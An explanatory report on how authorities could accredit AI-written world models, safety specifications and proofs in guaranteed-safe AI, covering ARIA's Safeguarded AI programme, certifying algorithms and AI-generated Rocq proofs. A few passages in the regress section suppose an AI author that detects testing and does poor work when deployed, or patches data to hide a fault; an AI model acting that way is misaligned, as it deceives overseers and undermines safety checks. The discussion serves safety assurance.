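# Accrediting world models and safety specifications built by AI systems

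## What accreditation means and what would be accredited

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety in which developers equip an AI system with a quantitative guarantee about its behaviour. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) defines the family by three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states formally which outcomes are acceptable, often as a limit on the probability of harm. A verifier produces the guarantee by showing that the system meets the specification in the world the model describes. In the strongest case, the guarantee is a proof, and the verifier also produces a proof certificate, a record that a small program called a proof checker can check, so people don't have to trust whoever found the proof.

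Engineers have written such models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars. For systems that deal with people, economies or ecosystems, Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that handwritten models can be accurate enough, and they expect machine learning or language models to build the world model. They also consider AI-written specifications whose parts humans audit. The proof would then depend on premises that no human wrote. Accreditation is the decision about whether those premises are fit to rely on, which somebody with authority over the system, such as a regulator or a purchasing agency, would have to make.

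### A battery as an example

Take an invented case. An AI controller sets how fast a large grid battery charges and discharges. The battery becomes dangerous above 55 °C, so the safety specification is that its temperature never exceeds 55 °C. The world model treats the battery as a single lump that warms when current flows and loses heat to the outside air:

C · dT/dt = Q − k · (T − T_air)

T is the battery's temperature, C its heat capacity, Q the heat from the current and k the strength of the cooling. In the model, k is 10 kW per degree and the air never gets warmer than 30 °C. A proof shows that the controller never sets a current that produces more than 200 kW of heat. At 50 °C the cooling removes at least 10 × (50 − 30) = 200 kW, which is the most heat the current can produce, so a battery that starts below 50 °C cannot get hotter than that, and the specification holds with five degrees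 to spare.

Suppose one of the battery's two fans fails and k drops to 5 kW per degree. At full load on a 30 °C day, the battery then warms toward 70 °C. With both fans running on a 40 °C day, it warms toward 60 °C. The proof is still correct in both cases, because it covered only a battery with working fans in mild weather. The specification also has a weakness, because T is an average and one faulty cell can overheat while the average stays at 48 °C. The trust base is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold but that the proof does not establish. Here it includes the cooling, the weather, the averaging, the sensors and the proof checker.

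Doubt about the model can also be quantified. In a simple case from Dalrymple and colleagues, the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, and a specification proved relative to the model then holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the battery's steps are hours and ε is one in a million, the bound over a year of 8,760 hours is about 99.1%, which leaves up to a 0.9% chance of a breach even if the proof is correct. The proof doesn't establish ε, so an authority would have to get it from evidence about the model.

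### Verification, validation, certification and tool qualification

Verification means checking that something meets its stated description, as in the proof about the battery controller. Validation means checking that the description itself matches the world or the intention behind it, for example by switching off a fan on a real battery and comparing the temperatures with the model's predictions.

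Verification against a specification closes only one of the four gaps that *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) identifies between what people want and what software does in operation. This is the conformance gap, between the specification and the program. The evaluation gap opens when a program passes the tests its builder can see but does not meet the specification those tests sample. Keeping the assurance tests away from the builder closes it. The other two are the requirement gap, between what stakeholders need and what the specification states, and the model gap, between the assumed environment and the real one. In the battery example, the averaged temperature belongs to the requirement gap and the broken fan to the model gap. Sion and April do not claim to close either of these by verification, and assign them to human approval and feedback from operation.

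An AI-written specification and an AI-written world model would fall in those two gaps, and experience in aviation suggests that these gaps are where the danger is. In *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011), the computer scientist John Rushby concluded from incident reports and anecdotal evidence that essentially all flight software failures came from improper requirements and none from programming errors.

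Certification usually means a formal statement by an outside party that a product, process or person meets stated requirements. Tool qualification is narrower: it is the evidence that safety standards require before engineers may rely on a software tool whose output they do not otherwise check. Rushby explains that aircraft developers normally use unqualified compilers, which is one reason they must test the compiled code so extensively. A qualified compiler might let them replace that testing with analysis of the source code. An AI that writes world models resembles a compiler in that its errors can pass directly into the product, but this does not settle whether the aviation rules for tools (DO-330) could cover such an AI.

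### Two official senses of accreditation

The word "accreditation" has two established meanings. In its instruction on modelling and simulation, the US Department of Defense, or DoD (2024), defines it as the official certification that a model or simulation "is acceptable for use for a specific purpose". The accreditation authority is whoever is responsible for approving that use. DoD policy ties the decision to a specific intended use, which means a detailed statement of the problems the user wants to address, how the user will apply the model and what sort of output it gives. Under the same policy, validation measures how accurate the model is for that use. An authority could therefore accredit the battery model for deciding whether to connect one controller to one installation in air below 30 °C, but that accreditation would not cover a desert site.

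The other sense comes from conformity assessment, the work of testing laboratories and inspection bodies. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), vocabulary standard 17000, reserves "accreditation" for a third party's attestation that an assessment body is competent, impartial and consistent in specific activities. A laboratory can therefore be accredited in this sense, but a battery model cannot.

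The ISO/IEC terms do not quite allow acceptance of a model to be called "certification", although that name would avoid the clash. Certification there is attestation by a third party with no user interest in the object. ISO/IEC count purchasers as second parties, along with regulators who implement legislation to protect consumers and the public, and they note that no term exists for second-party attestation. The vocabulary therefore arguably has no name for what a regulator does when it accepts a world model itself. From here on, "accreditation" has the defence sense of an authority's formal decision that a model, specification or tool is acceptable for a stated use.

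### Four things an authority could accept

According to ISO/IEC, requirements can apply to products, processes, data, designs, persons and bodies, among other things. For AI-written premises, the list reduces to four candidates, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

An authority could accept the finished artefact, such as version 3 of the battery model together with its specification. The DoD instruction works this way. It requires a record of at least the version, the intended use, the acceptance criteria, the data sources, the checks and their results, the known limitations and the name of the decision-maker. Each decision covers only one version, so if the AI revises the model every week as the cells age, the authority faces a new decision every week. Some authorities also won't assess a model on its own. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies only complete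 aircraft or engines. Rushby reports that this is because many hazards arise from unexpected interactions between supposedly separate systems. An energy regulator might likewise refuse to consider the model apart from the battery, its fans and its fire suppression.

Accepting the AI that generated the artefact would avoid the weekly decisions, since one judgement would cover everything the AI writes within some range of problems. It is also the most demanding option, because the authority would need grounds to believe that the next model the AI writes will be sound before anyone has seen it. Those grounds are hard to establish because an examiner has few design decisions to trace. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* notes that when a system gets its capability from learning, the engineering principles that guide ordinary design are absent.

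A third option is for the authority to accredit the process, including the data the AI receives, the tests each draft must pass and the points at which an engineer must sign. Two runs of the same process can produce different battery models, so the authority would have to rely mainly on the tests and signatures.

Finally, an authority could accept the people or bodies that review the artefact and leave the judgement to them. The FAA already does some of this in aviation, where it approves manufacturers' own engineers to carry out much of the oversight of aircraft software. For the battery, the regulator might recognise a firm as competent in thermal modelling. This is accreditation in the ISO/IEC sense, and it does not establish whether a given model is right. It also requires a method for reviewers to be competent in. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an overview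 by the Center for Democracy and Technology, calls the assessment of AI systems an open technical and policy challenge because assessors still struggle to build evaluations that measure what they intend.

### Why standards for human authors lean on process

Safety standards for software mostly cover how the software is made, largely because testing can't show that failures are rare enough. US guidance accepts a catastrophic failure condition on an airliner if its probability is around 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. *Aircraft Software Certification*, a set of slides by Rushby, gives one derivation of this figure. A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about 10⁷ hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions, then each condition may occur about once in 10⁹ hours. Random testing can measure failure probabilities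 down to about 10⁻⁴. According to Rushby, demonstrating 10⁻⁹ would take 114,000 years of testing.

The aviation guidelines, DO-178B and its successor DO-178C, rely on activities and documents. Rushby gives the reasoning in *Scientific Certification*: "Because we cannot demonstrate how well we've done, we'll show how hard we've tried". DO-178B lists 66 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic and 28 for software at the lowest level that has any objectives. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, Graydon and Holloway observe that no requirement in DO-178C directly measures the software's contribution to safety, or even its correctness.

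Why should effort make failure rarer? Rushby offers an answer in terms of possible perfection, where perfect software is software that never suffers a safety failure however long it runs:

P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure, if imperfect)

Reviews, traceability and similar practices can raise an assessor's confidence that the software is perfect, and so lower the first factor, the probability of imperfection. They cannot measure a failure rate. Rushby guesses from the incident record that DO-178B at its strictest level lowers the probability of imperfection only to about 10⁻⁴, and that extensive testing of whole aircraft provides the remaining assurance.

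Even that modest credit may depend on who does the work. Graydon and Holloway consider that a standard might succeed because developers learn good practice from it, or because it keeps incompetent organisations out. They also allow that it might contribute little, and that compliance and safety might both result from the developers' care. Rushby similarly worried that work outsourced to firms with no tradition of safety culture could follow the letter of DO-178B but lack whatever had made it work elsewhere.

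A human team needs months to produce a complete set of plans, reviews and trace tables, so the documents' existence is some evidence that the team took care. An AI can generate the same documents in an afternoon, so their existence is much weaker evidence of care. An AI also has no obvious counterpart to professional qualifications or a career of earlier projects, and nobody has a long operating record that links an AI's paperwork to the safety of what it built. In *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding*, Wei and Zhu (2026) see no path to certification under DO-178C or its industrial and automotive counterparts for code that people accept with minimal review.

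Independence also suffers. DO-178B requires people outside the development team to meet some of the objectives. Sion and April argue that when one agent writes the software, the tests and the expected results, all three can be consistent but wrong, because they come from a single reading of the specification. Their experiment, on three services with 46 deliberately planted faults, also found a milder problem. The AI builder's programs were correct, but its tests missed subtle interactions, and a verifier that started with a fresh context caught more of the faults. Passing the builder's tests was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed.

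An AI author is in one respect easier to assess than a human one, because an authority can give it hundreds of modelling problems with known answers and count its mistakes. The authority could hardly ask that of an engineering firm. The count supports a decision about the battery only to the extent that the test problems resemble the battery.

### The law in December 2026

No AI law in force in the United States or the European Union appears to require accreditation of a world model or a safety specification, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The closest requirement is the DoD instruction, which is departmental policy. It covers models that support DoD decisions, regardless of who or what wrote them, so an AI-written model of a battery on a military base would need accreditation if DoD relied on it.

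American state law has moved towards outside review, but not of world models or safety specifications. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on the most capable AI models, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes their common core as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Of the three, only Illinois also requires annual independent audits, which examine developers' compliance programmes (Cooley, 2026). A company could pass such an audit even if nobody had validated its world models, as long as it had followed its own programme.

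California's newer Senate Bill 813, which the governor signed in September 2026, sets up a voluntary scheme for independent verification organisations that would assess AI systems and models. It takes effect in January 2027 (California State Senate), and the responsible agency has until January 2028 to act on selecting and regulating the organisations (CalMatters bill digest). A companion bill creates a state registry of AI auditors. Virginia has ordered only a feasibility study of verification organisations. In Congress, a discussion draft from June 2026 would have the federal government license them and, according to DLA Piper (2026), have large developers retain them for audits.

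An amendment to the EU AI Act that took effect in July 2026 postponed the obligations for many high-risk systems. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems in Annex III.

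## What guaranteed-safe AI programmes intend AI to build

No law yet requires anyone to accredit a world model or a safety specification, but researchers have worked out in some detail which of these they want AI systems to write. Dalrymple and colleagues use a separate scale for each of the three components of guaranteed-safe AI: the world model, the safety specification and the verifier. Each scale ranks approaches by how much safety they would provide if they worked. Levels are not comparable across scales, so a level 5 world model does not necessarily provide as much safety as a level 5 verifier.

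| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data and the system's design | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Verdicts from a pool of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test against specific human-made models | Natural language that a black-box AI interprets | Standardised tests |
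| 3 | Causal models, possibly machine-generated, that human experts audit in full | Handwritten rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | Tests that fill a template at random |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law | Logic at the top level, with neural networks standing for some human concepts | Black-box fuzzing, in which a tool adapts its inputs to provoke failures |
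| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written parts, all of which humans audit | White-box fuzzing, which also uses the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Handwritten rules for comprehensive properties | Probabilistic inference that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything humans might want, in all contexts | Level 6 combined with white-box fuzzing |
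| 8 | | | Level 7 with a known bound on what a finite run leaves uncovered |
| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, including outright proof |
| 10 | | | Level 9 with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

### Where AI authorship enters

AI can write the world model at levels 1 to 3, and possibly at level 4. A level 1 model is a network trained to imitate its surroundings, and nobody can read its assumptions. At level 2, a learned system proposes causal models, which describe what causes what and with what probability. People test the system by checking whether it gives enough credence to particular models that scientists have already published. For the grid battery, they might check that it assigns a reasonable probability to the single-lump heating equation. Level 4 requires a proof that the model, despite leaving out detail, doesn't exclude anything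 that physics allows.

A model's place on this scale depends largely on how people check it. Dalrymple and colleagues put a world model that a language model writes as a program at level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how far people audit it. The same file could move from level 2 to level 3 once experts have finished reading it. A model that a machine infers from data would be at level 2, or at level 4 if it passes further checks. Dalrymple and colleagues expect predictive accuracy to be the main difficulty with world models written by language models. For those learned from data, they warn that many methods make confident but wrong predictions in new situations.

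At level 5 of the specification scale, AI systems synthesise the parts of a specification and humans audit every one. Auditing the parts may not be enough. Suppose an AI writes one clause requiring the battery's temperature to stay below 55 °C and another defining that temperature as the average of the sensor readings. An engineer could reasonably approve either clause alone, but together they allow a single cell to overheat. AI also influences specifications at levels 2 and 4, where it decides what they mean. For example, a black-box system that interprets the rule "do not endanger the neighbours" decides in practice which neighbours count and what endangers them.

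Dalrymple and colleagues treat AI authorship differently on their verifier scale. Levels 1 to 5 are kinds of testing, and levels 6 and 7 would achieve full coverage only after infinite time. They consider level 8, 9 or 10 necessary for strong guarantees. They add that level 9 is sufficient for a formal proof, because people then need to understand only the short program that checks it. At level 4 of the world-model scale, people similarly would not need to read the model itself, but Dalrymple and colleagues expect that deriving a useful model from physics would take an immense amount of computation.

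The definition of guaranteed-safe AI sets no minimum level for the other two components. It does require the specification to encode society's criteria for risk, ideally after collective deliberation, and the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification. One system may also mix levels, for instance by modelling the battery's sensors rigorously and the people who operate it more loosely. An authority would therefore have to assess each part of a world model separately, because a high level for the sensors doesn't support the assumptions about the operators.

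### ARIA's original design

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme that set out to build such a system. The programme's early thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed a "gatekeeper" that would keep an autonomous AI system within agreed limits by requiring proofs about its behaviour. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, would be adapted for three jobs. The first is to construct the world model and the specifications. The second is to drive the search for proofs and produce certificates for a formally verified proof checker. The third is to act as a controller whose behaviour is easier to verify, with a more cautious backup policy for cases where verification fails.

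Dalrymple wanted AI systems that could extract physical parameters from spreadsheets, engineering drawings and charts, take equations from scientific papers, and conjecture models from data alone. They would discuss components of a model in something like code review, "with humans or potentially with each other". They would also propose patches to make inconsistent data plausible. An authority would have reason to check those patches closely, since a patch to the battery's log could delete the record of a fan failure.

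The specifications would often compare what happens under the AI's control with what would have happened otherwise. Dalrymple's example limits the probability that an AI controller harms somebody who would have been unharmed had the AI done nothing. Applied to the battery, it would read:

P(fire under the controller, and no fire if the controller had done nothing) ≤ agreed limit

This makes the specification depend on the world model, which has to describe the battery both when it is idle and when it is working. If the model overestimates how often an idle battery catches fire, the specification leaves out some of the fires that the controller causes. A reviewer who examined only the formula would miss the error.

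Dalrymple wrote that the AI's models "must be audited by teams of humans" because they would serve as "a root of trust for the system's certification". The models would be written in a modelling language that people could understand. Human experts would supervise AI "copilots", and groups of stakeholders would deliberate about acceptable risk. The thesis aimed at world-model levels 2 to 4, although requiring a full human audit would arguably exclude level 2. It accepted verifier levels 7 to 9, the lowest of which is one level below the threshold that Dalrymple and colleagues give for strong guarantees.

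Dalrymple also chose the first applications cautiously. A suitable field needed a solid scientific consensus, phenomena that people could measure in detail, behaviour that was not highly sensitive to small differences in starting conditions, and an existing controller or predictor for comparison. Candidates included electricity grids and supply chains. Teams were to draft some models and specifications by hand before the AI tools were ready. Under these conditions, experts would have had a fair chance of noticing a bad model. But the conditions exclude many of the settings where Dalrymple and colleagues thought AI-written models would be necessary, such as the world economy or sensitive ecosystems.

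### The change of course

ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single organisation for the machine-learning work. Its call for proposals described a secure production facility where contained frontier AI would produce narrower applications with mathematical guarantees. ARIA cancelled the award in late 2025. In an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had exceeded his expectations over the past year. He now expected many of the capabilities the team would have developed to arrive soon anyway, and thought it more likely than not that he would not have selected any team.

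Version 2.0 of the thesis followed in May 2026, after Nora Ammann had replaced Dalrymple as programme director. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann reports that the £18 million moved to tooling, meaning the formal languages, databases, proof checkers and review interfaces that fleets of AI agents are to use to produce verified artefacts. She writes that the programme also changed direction because timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers had become less likely. It therefore turned towards making society more resilient.

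Before the cancellation, the plan was for one institution with strong security to adapt AI models to write world models. The new plan relies on general-purpose models from commercial developers, working with open-source tools. An authority would probably know less about how these models were developed than about models built for the task. The move to AI authors is still incomplete. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the theory teams are defining modelling languages for teams of humans "and, later, AI systems".

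ARIA also narrowed the field of application, making cybersecurity the initial focus. Its *Safeguarded AI* page announces that ARIA dropped a planned call for cyber-physical projects, where software controls physical equipment, although existing projects could finish. ARIA offered £20 million in a May 2026 call and is now funding eight projects with £22 million. Their subjects range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices.

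Software needs a much smaller world model than a power grid does. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), confines its claims to "pure cyber", meaning attacks that consist of sending bits through wires. ARIA argues that the routes for such attacks are bounded and that people could in principle describe them all. The definition leaves out phishing, badly configured systems, compromised suppliers and physical leakage from hardware. ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks.

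One of the call's example projects would verify the software that decides which devices may connect to each other over WireGuard, a protocol for encrypted connections. The specification requires that only authenticated and authorised devices can learn about and reach the resources that policy allows them, including when keys change or an administrator revokes access. The proof would assume that the encrypted tunnel works and that whoever issues identities does so correctly, so both would still have to be trusted. If a clerk issued a valid identity to an impostor, the impostor could gain access even though the proof was correct.

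ARIA acknowledges that a specification may be incomplete and a threat model may omit real attacks, so it uses an independent red team hired to break each system. The projects run in eight-week cycles, with six weeks of building and proving, one week of attacks and one week of review. Teams must also publish their specifications and proofs. This is a useful precedent for accreditation because the attackers test each system's assumptions as well as its code, and leave a record of how it held up. However, a week of attacks will mostly miss faults that take a skilled attacker longer to find.

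Ammann writes that as proof search grows, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which humans must understand and audit. She adds that a regulator who accepts a vendor's safety case needs good reason to believe that the proof concerns the system in question. The programme still hopes to reach energy, transport and scientific modelling. For models of the climate or the economy, Ammann suggests that verification may have to aim at consistency instead of correctness. That would give an authority a considerably weaker result, since a consistent model can be wrong about the world.

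The call for proposals argues for AI-assisted proof on the grounds that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". This is right about the search for proofs, because a small program can check the result. Ammann is less certain about the programme as a whole. Her thesis assumes that AI agents can greatly speed up formal work without anybody trusting them blindly, but it leaves open how much they can help, since that depends on how aligned and reliable they are. ARIA is therefore watching whether alignment methods keep working as AI advances, and whether it should assume that frontier models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030.

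### The regress argument

The same question can be put as an argument against the whole approach:

1. A guarantee holds only relative to its world model and its specification.
2. If nobody has grounds to trust the author of these, somebody independent must check them.
3. People cannot check them at the rate at which AI systems can write them.
4. If AI systems do the checking, somebody must have grounds to trust those systems.

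The checking systems then need to be checked themselves, just as the author did. If all four statements are true, a proof about one AI system rests on unexamined trust in another. That would be a serious problem for guaranteed-safe AI, which is attractive largely because it promises safety without such trust.

A guarantee holds only if its premises are true. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that this is not a special weakness, because every strategy for safe AI relies on beliefs about the real world that could be false, and a world model makes those beliefs explicit. For example, a self-driving car that covers a million miles safely seems to have a failure rate below one in a million miles, but that estimate assumes other drivers will keep behaving as they did. They may drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them. The assumption that their behaviour won't change is easy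 to overlook in a test report, but it would be written into a world model, where a regulator could challenge it.

This is a good reply to anyone who would rather rely on tests, but it doesn't stop the regress. An explicit assumption helps only if someone competent reads it and recognises that it is wrong. The cooling rate in the battery model was explicit, for example, but it became wrong when a fan failed.

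Weaker premises are a more practical remedy. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend models that allow a whole set of behaviours wherever the truth is uncertain, so that the proof has to cover all of them. Suppose the battery model allows cooling of anywhere from 5 to 10 kW per degree and air temperatures up to 40 °C. To keep the battery below 50 °C, the controller must then limit the heat to 5 × (50 − 40) = 50 kW, a quarter of the earlier 200 kW. If heat rises with the square of the current, that halves the current. The owner gets less performance, but the guarantee still holds with a broken fan on a hot day, and the authority has less to take on trust. The averaged temperature is still a problem, because that problem does not come from the assumptions about cooling or weather.

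Dalrymple and colleagues describe an AI agent that would train only on mathematics and computer science and interact only with a theorem prover. It would know little about the outside world, which limits what it could scheme to do there. This might give an authority some reason to trust an AI that finds proofs. The same reasoning does not apply to an AI that writes world models, because that job requires knowledge of the world.

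An authority also cannot assume that an AI author tried hard. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that tests cannot easily rule out an AI system that detects when it is being tested and behaves differently. Such an author could do careful work on trial problems and poor work on the real battery, and a specification written with half the effort may look just like a finished one.

The claim that people cannot keep up has some support, since Ammann writes that AI agents now produce more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months. But people don't have to read all of it. If small programs check the proofs, the experts can concentrate on the specifications and assumptions. ARIA is also funding interfaces meant to let a small team audit the work of a much larger fleet of agents. Dalrymple and colleagues add that good specifications are reusable, which would spread the work of checking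 over many systems. This is persuasive for something like the WireGuard project. Its central property takes a sentence or two in English, and the formal version might be short enough for several experts to study for weeks.

It is less persuasive where the world model has to include people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both interpretable and highly accurate, and suggest modelling people as a set of possible behaviours, as with the battery's cooling. For a chatbot, a set wide enough to be safe would probably include a user who acts on the worst reading of any advice, and hardly any useful chatbot could be proved safe for that user.

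They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. Even if they are right, the accurate model might exist only inside the AI system, in a form that no authority could assess. Accreditation depends on being able to recognise a good model, so the existence of one is not enough.

AI checkers do not always need as much trust as AI authors. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could criticise proposed specifications and generate cases in which two candidate specifications disagree. If an AI reviewer reports that one cell can reach 70 °C while the average stays at 48 °C, an engineer can confirm this without trusting the reviewer. But if the reviewer reports that it found nothing, the engineer has to trust it. An authority could reduce the need for trust by planting known errors, of the kind an AI author would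 make, and counting how many the reviewer catches. Using several reviewers helps to the extent that they miss different errors.

The argument also assumes that every check comes from a person or an AI system, but measurements can check a world model too. Engineers can run the fan test on a real battery, and monitors can keep comparing temperatures with the model's predictions while the system runs. Such checks could end the regress for the parts of a world model that people can test under the right conditions. They help less with rare events, which were a large part of the reason for wanting a proof. Measurement also can't determine how much risk of fire is acceptable, so people have to decide that, even if an AI system drafts the clause.

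## Proofs found by AI and checked by small programs

The regress argument is weakest when applied to the proof itself, because a small program can check any proof an AI system finds. Programmers were already using small programs to check proofs found by larger ones decades ago, to guard against bugs in their own software.

### Certifying algorithms

Suppose a program reports that 8,051 is not a prime number. To be sure of this, a user would have to study the program or repeat its work. But if the program also outputs the factors 83 and 97, the user can multiply them and get 8,051, which proves the result even if the program is full of bugs or guessed the answer.

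A certifying algorithm outputs evidence of this kind with every answer. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) defines it as a program that takes an input x and returns an output y and a witness w. A separate checker accepts the three only if w proves that y is a correct output for x. Here x is 8,051, y is "not prime" and w is the pair of factors. The developers of LEDA, an algorithm library, adopted the idea around 1995 and rewrote all of the library's algorithms to fit it. After that, a wrong answer could go unnoticed only if the checker missed the fault in the witness.

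The checker can be far simpler than the program it checks. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) describes graph algorithms too complex to verify formally, but whose checker fits on one page and can be verified. *A proof system for graph (non)-isomorphism verification* (2021) repeats earlier advice that a checker should either have a simple logical structure or come with a formal proof, and that its running time should preferably grow no faster than the size of its input.

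Two factors are enough to prove that a number is composite, but proving that no schedule can satisfy a set of constraints usually takes longer evidence. SAT solvers look for ways to make a logical formula true. If there are none, a solver can output a chain of small deductions, called resolution steps, that proves this by ending in a contradiction. One step might combine "the fan is on or the battery is hot" with "the fan is off or the alarm sounds" to get "the battery is hot or the alarm sounds". The chain may have millions of steps, but each is trivial to check.

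Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq apply the same principle to almost any mathematical statement. They check proofs with a relatively small program called the kernel. An AI system can write the proof by any method, and the kernel accepts it only if every step follows from the rules.

### A proof about the battery's temperature

A simplified version of the battery controller shows what such a proof does and does not establish. Let x be the number of degrees by which the battery is above or below its target of 43 °C. After each minute, nine tenths of the deviation remains and outside influences add a disturbance w of at most one degree in either direction:

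x' = 0.9x + w, with |w| ≤ 1

Here x' is the deviation one minute later. The specification is |x| ≤ 12, which keeps the battery at or below 55 °C. An AI system proposes a certificate consisting of a single claim, that a battery which starts within 10 degrees of its target will always stay within 10 degrees. Checking it takes two lines:

1. If |x| ≤ 10 now, then |x'| ≤ 0.9 · 10 + 1 = 10, so the battery is still within 10 degrees a minute later. The same argument applies to the next minute, and to every minute after that.
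2. Since 10 is less than 12, a battery within 10 degrees of its target meets the specification.

These two lines cover every possible sequence of disturbances, for as long as the battery runs. The check is the same whether the AI derived the number 10 from the equation, found it by running a million simulations or picked it at random. If the AI had proposed 8, the checker would have computed 0.9 · 8 + 1 = 8.2 and rejected the certificate. That would mean only that this certificate failed to show the battery was safe, not that the battery was dangerous.

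Now suppose the true disturbance can reach 1.5 degrees. A battery that starts 10 degrees above its target and gets the full disturbance every minute passes the 12-degree limit after five minutes. Its deviation then approaches 15 degrees, because 0.9 · 15 + 1.5 = 15, and its temperature approaches 58 °C. As with the broken fan, the proof is still valid but the battery overheats. No proof checker could have detected this error, because the size of the disturbance is a fact about batteries and weather that only evidence about the world model can establish.

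An authority can still use the proof to work out how good that evidence has to be. A battery that starts within 12 degrees of its target stays within that range as long as 0.9 · 12 + w ≤ 12, so the disturbance w can be as large as 1.2 degrees. Engineers therefore need convincing evidence that the maximum disturbance is no more than 1.2 degrees, but they don't need its exact value.

### The Anthropic and Theorem proofs

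AI systems can now produce proofs that nobody could check by hand. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes work with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of varied inputs to see if any make it crash.

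A fuzz-test entry point is a small program that passes arbitrary data to part of a library. The project turned 239 of them into theorems. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each theorem covers every input under 64 MB and concerns whether the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. Claude wrote the proofs and Rocq's kernel checked them. The work took a few weeks.

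The proofs run to about 180 million lines. A Russian-language article, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), gives the typical proof length as about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. One person reading 1,000 lines an hour would need about 90 working years to read all the proofs, but a proof checker makes reading them unnecessary.

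Trying to prove the theorem can also reveal bugs. If some input crashes the program, the theorem is false and can't be proved, so the attempt tends to get stuck near the fault. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the widely used library libexpat. The theorem's guarantee covers only the repaired versions of those programs.

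Starting from fuzz tests was sensible, because the tests already existed and the AI didn't have to decide what "safe" meant. It also limited what the theorems proved. A decompression library that returned the wrong file without crashing could satisfy such a theorem, unless the test included an assertion that compared the files.

The project also tried more ambitious specifications. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib conforms to its published standard, RFC 1950. It also generated an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that the interpreter follows a formal description of Python's behavior. The team ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both this interpreter and standard Python. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the roughly 850 exceptions were all known edge cases. The proof could not have revealed these differences, because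 it shows only that the interpreter matches the formal description, not that the description matches standard Python.

Anyone who wants to rely on the 239 theorems still has to trust several things that Rocq did not check:

| What must be right | What could happen if it is wrong |
|---|---|
| Rocq's kernel and the axioms the proofs use | The kernel could accept a false theorem |
| The model of a RISC-V processor | A real chip could behave differently from the modelled one |
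| The model of Linux, with a fixed memory budget | The real system could respond in a way the proof never considered |
| The translation of each fuzz test into a theorem | The theorem could be weaker than the test |
| The choice of entry points and the 64 MB limit | Other functions or larger inputs could still cause a crash |
| The match between the proved program and the one in use | The guarantee might not apply to the user's program at all |

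The last row matters most in practice. The proofs concern single-threaded programs for RISC-V, a processor design, with all library code built into one file. Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them at run time to glibc, the usual C library on Linux. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, quotes this admission and reports that the function for comparing two pieces of text takes 14 instructions in the simpler library that Anthropic used, and 316 in the version that glibc selects for the x86 processor in Leip's project.

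Outsiders can check part of the result. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes, the specifications it could not prove, and the trusted components that were not yet public, and that it has invited independent verification. An authority would want the same for any proof it relied on, because a checker is of little use without the proof.

### The checker and its axioms

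After a checker verifies a proof, an authority still has to accept the checker, its axioms, the exact theorem, and the link between the object the theorem describes and the one deployed.

Proof checkers are small compared with the alternatives. *From Finite Enumeration to Universal Proof* (2026) compares two ways of verifying protections in cryptographic hardware. Earlier work ran 363 queries on two automated solvers, Z3 and CVC5, which never gave conflicting answers. But each solver has hundreds of thousands of lines of code that nobody has formally verified, and the queries covered only one value of a key parameter. The newer Lean proof covers all values, and most of its main theorems depend only on Lean's kernel.

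Small checkers can have bugs too. Linux lets users load small programs into the core of the operating system once a built-in verifier has checked that they are safe, and an extension called BCF allows some of these programs to come with a proof. *Keel* (2026) reports bugs in BCF's checker and presents a replacement, with proofs that the replacement's logic is sound, that it doesn't leak memory and that its running time grows only in proportion to the size of its input. AI tools helped write these proofs, and Lean checked them all.

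Verifying a checker this way means trusting another checker, in this case Lean's kernel. An authority can rely less on any single kernel by running the same proof through several, so that a false theorem would get through only if all of them accepted it. Lean (2026) lists independent kernels written in C++, Rust and Lean itself. Proof checking suits this redundancy unusually well because the rules are exact, so any disagreement between kernels indicates a bug.

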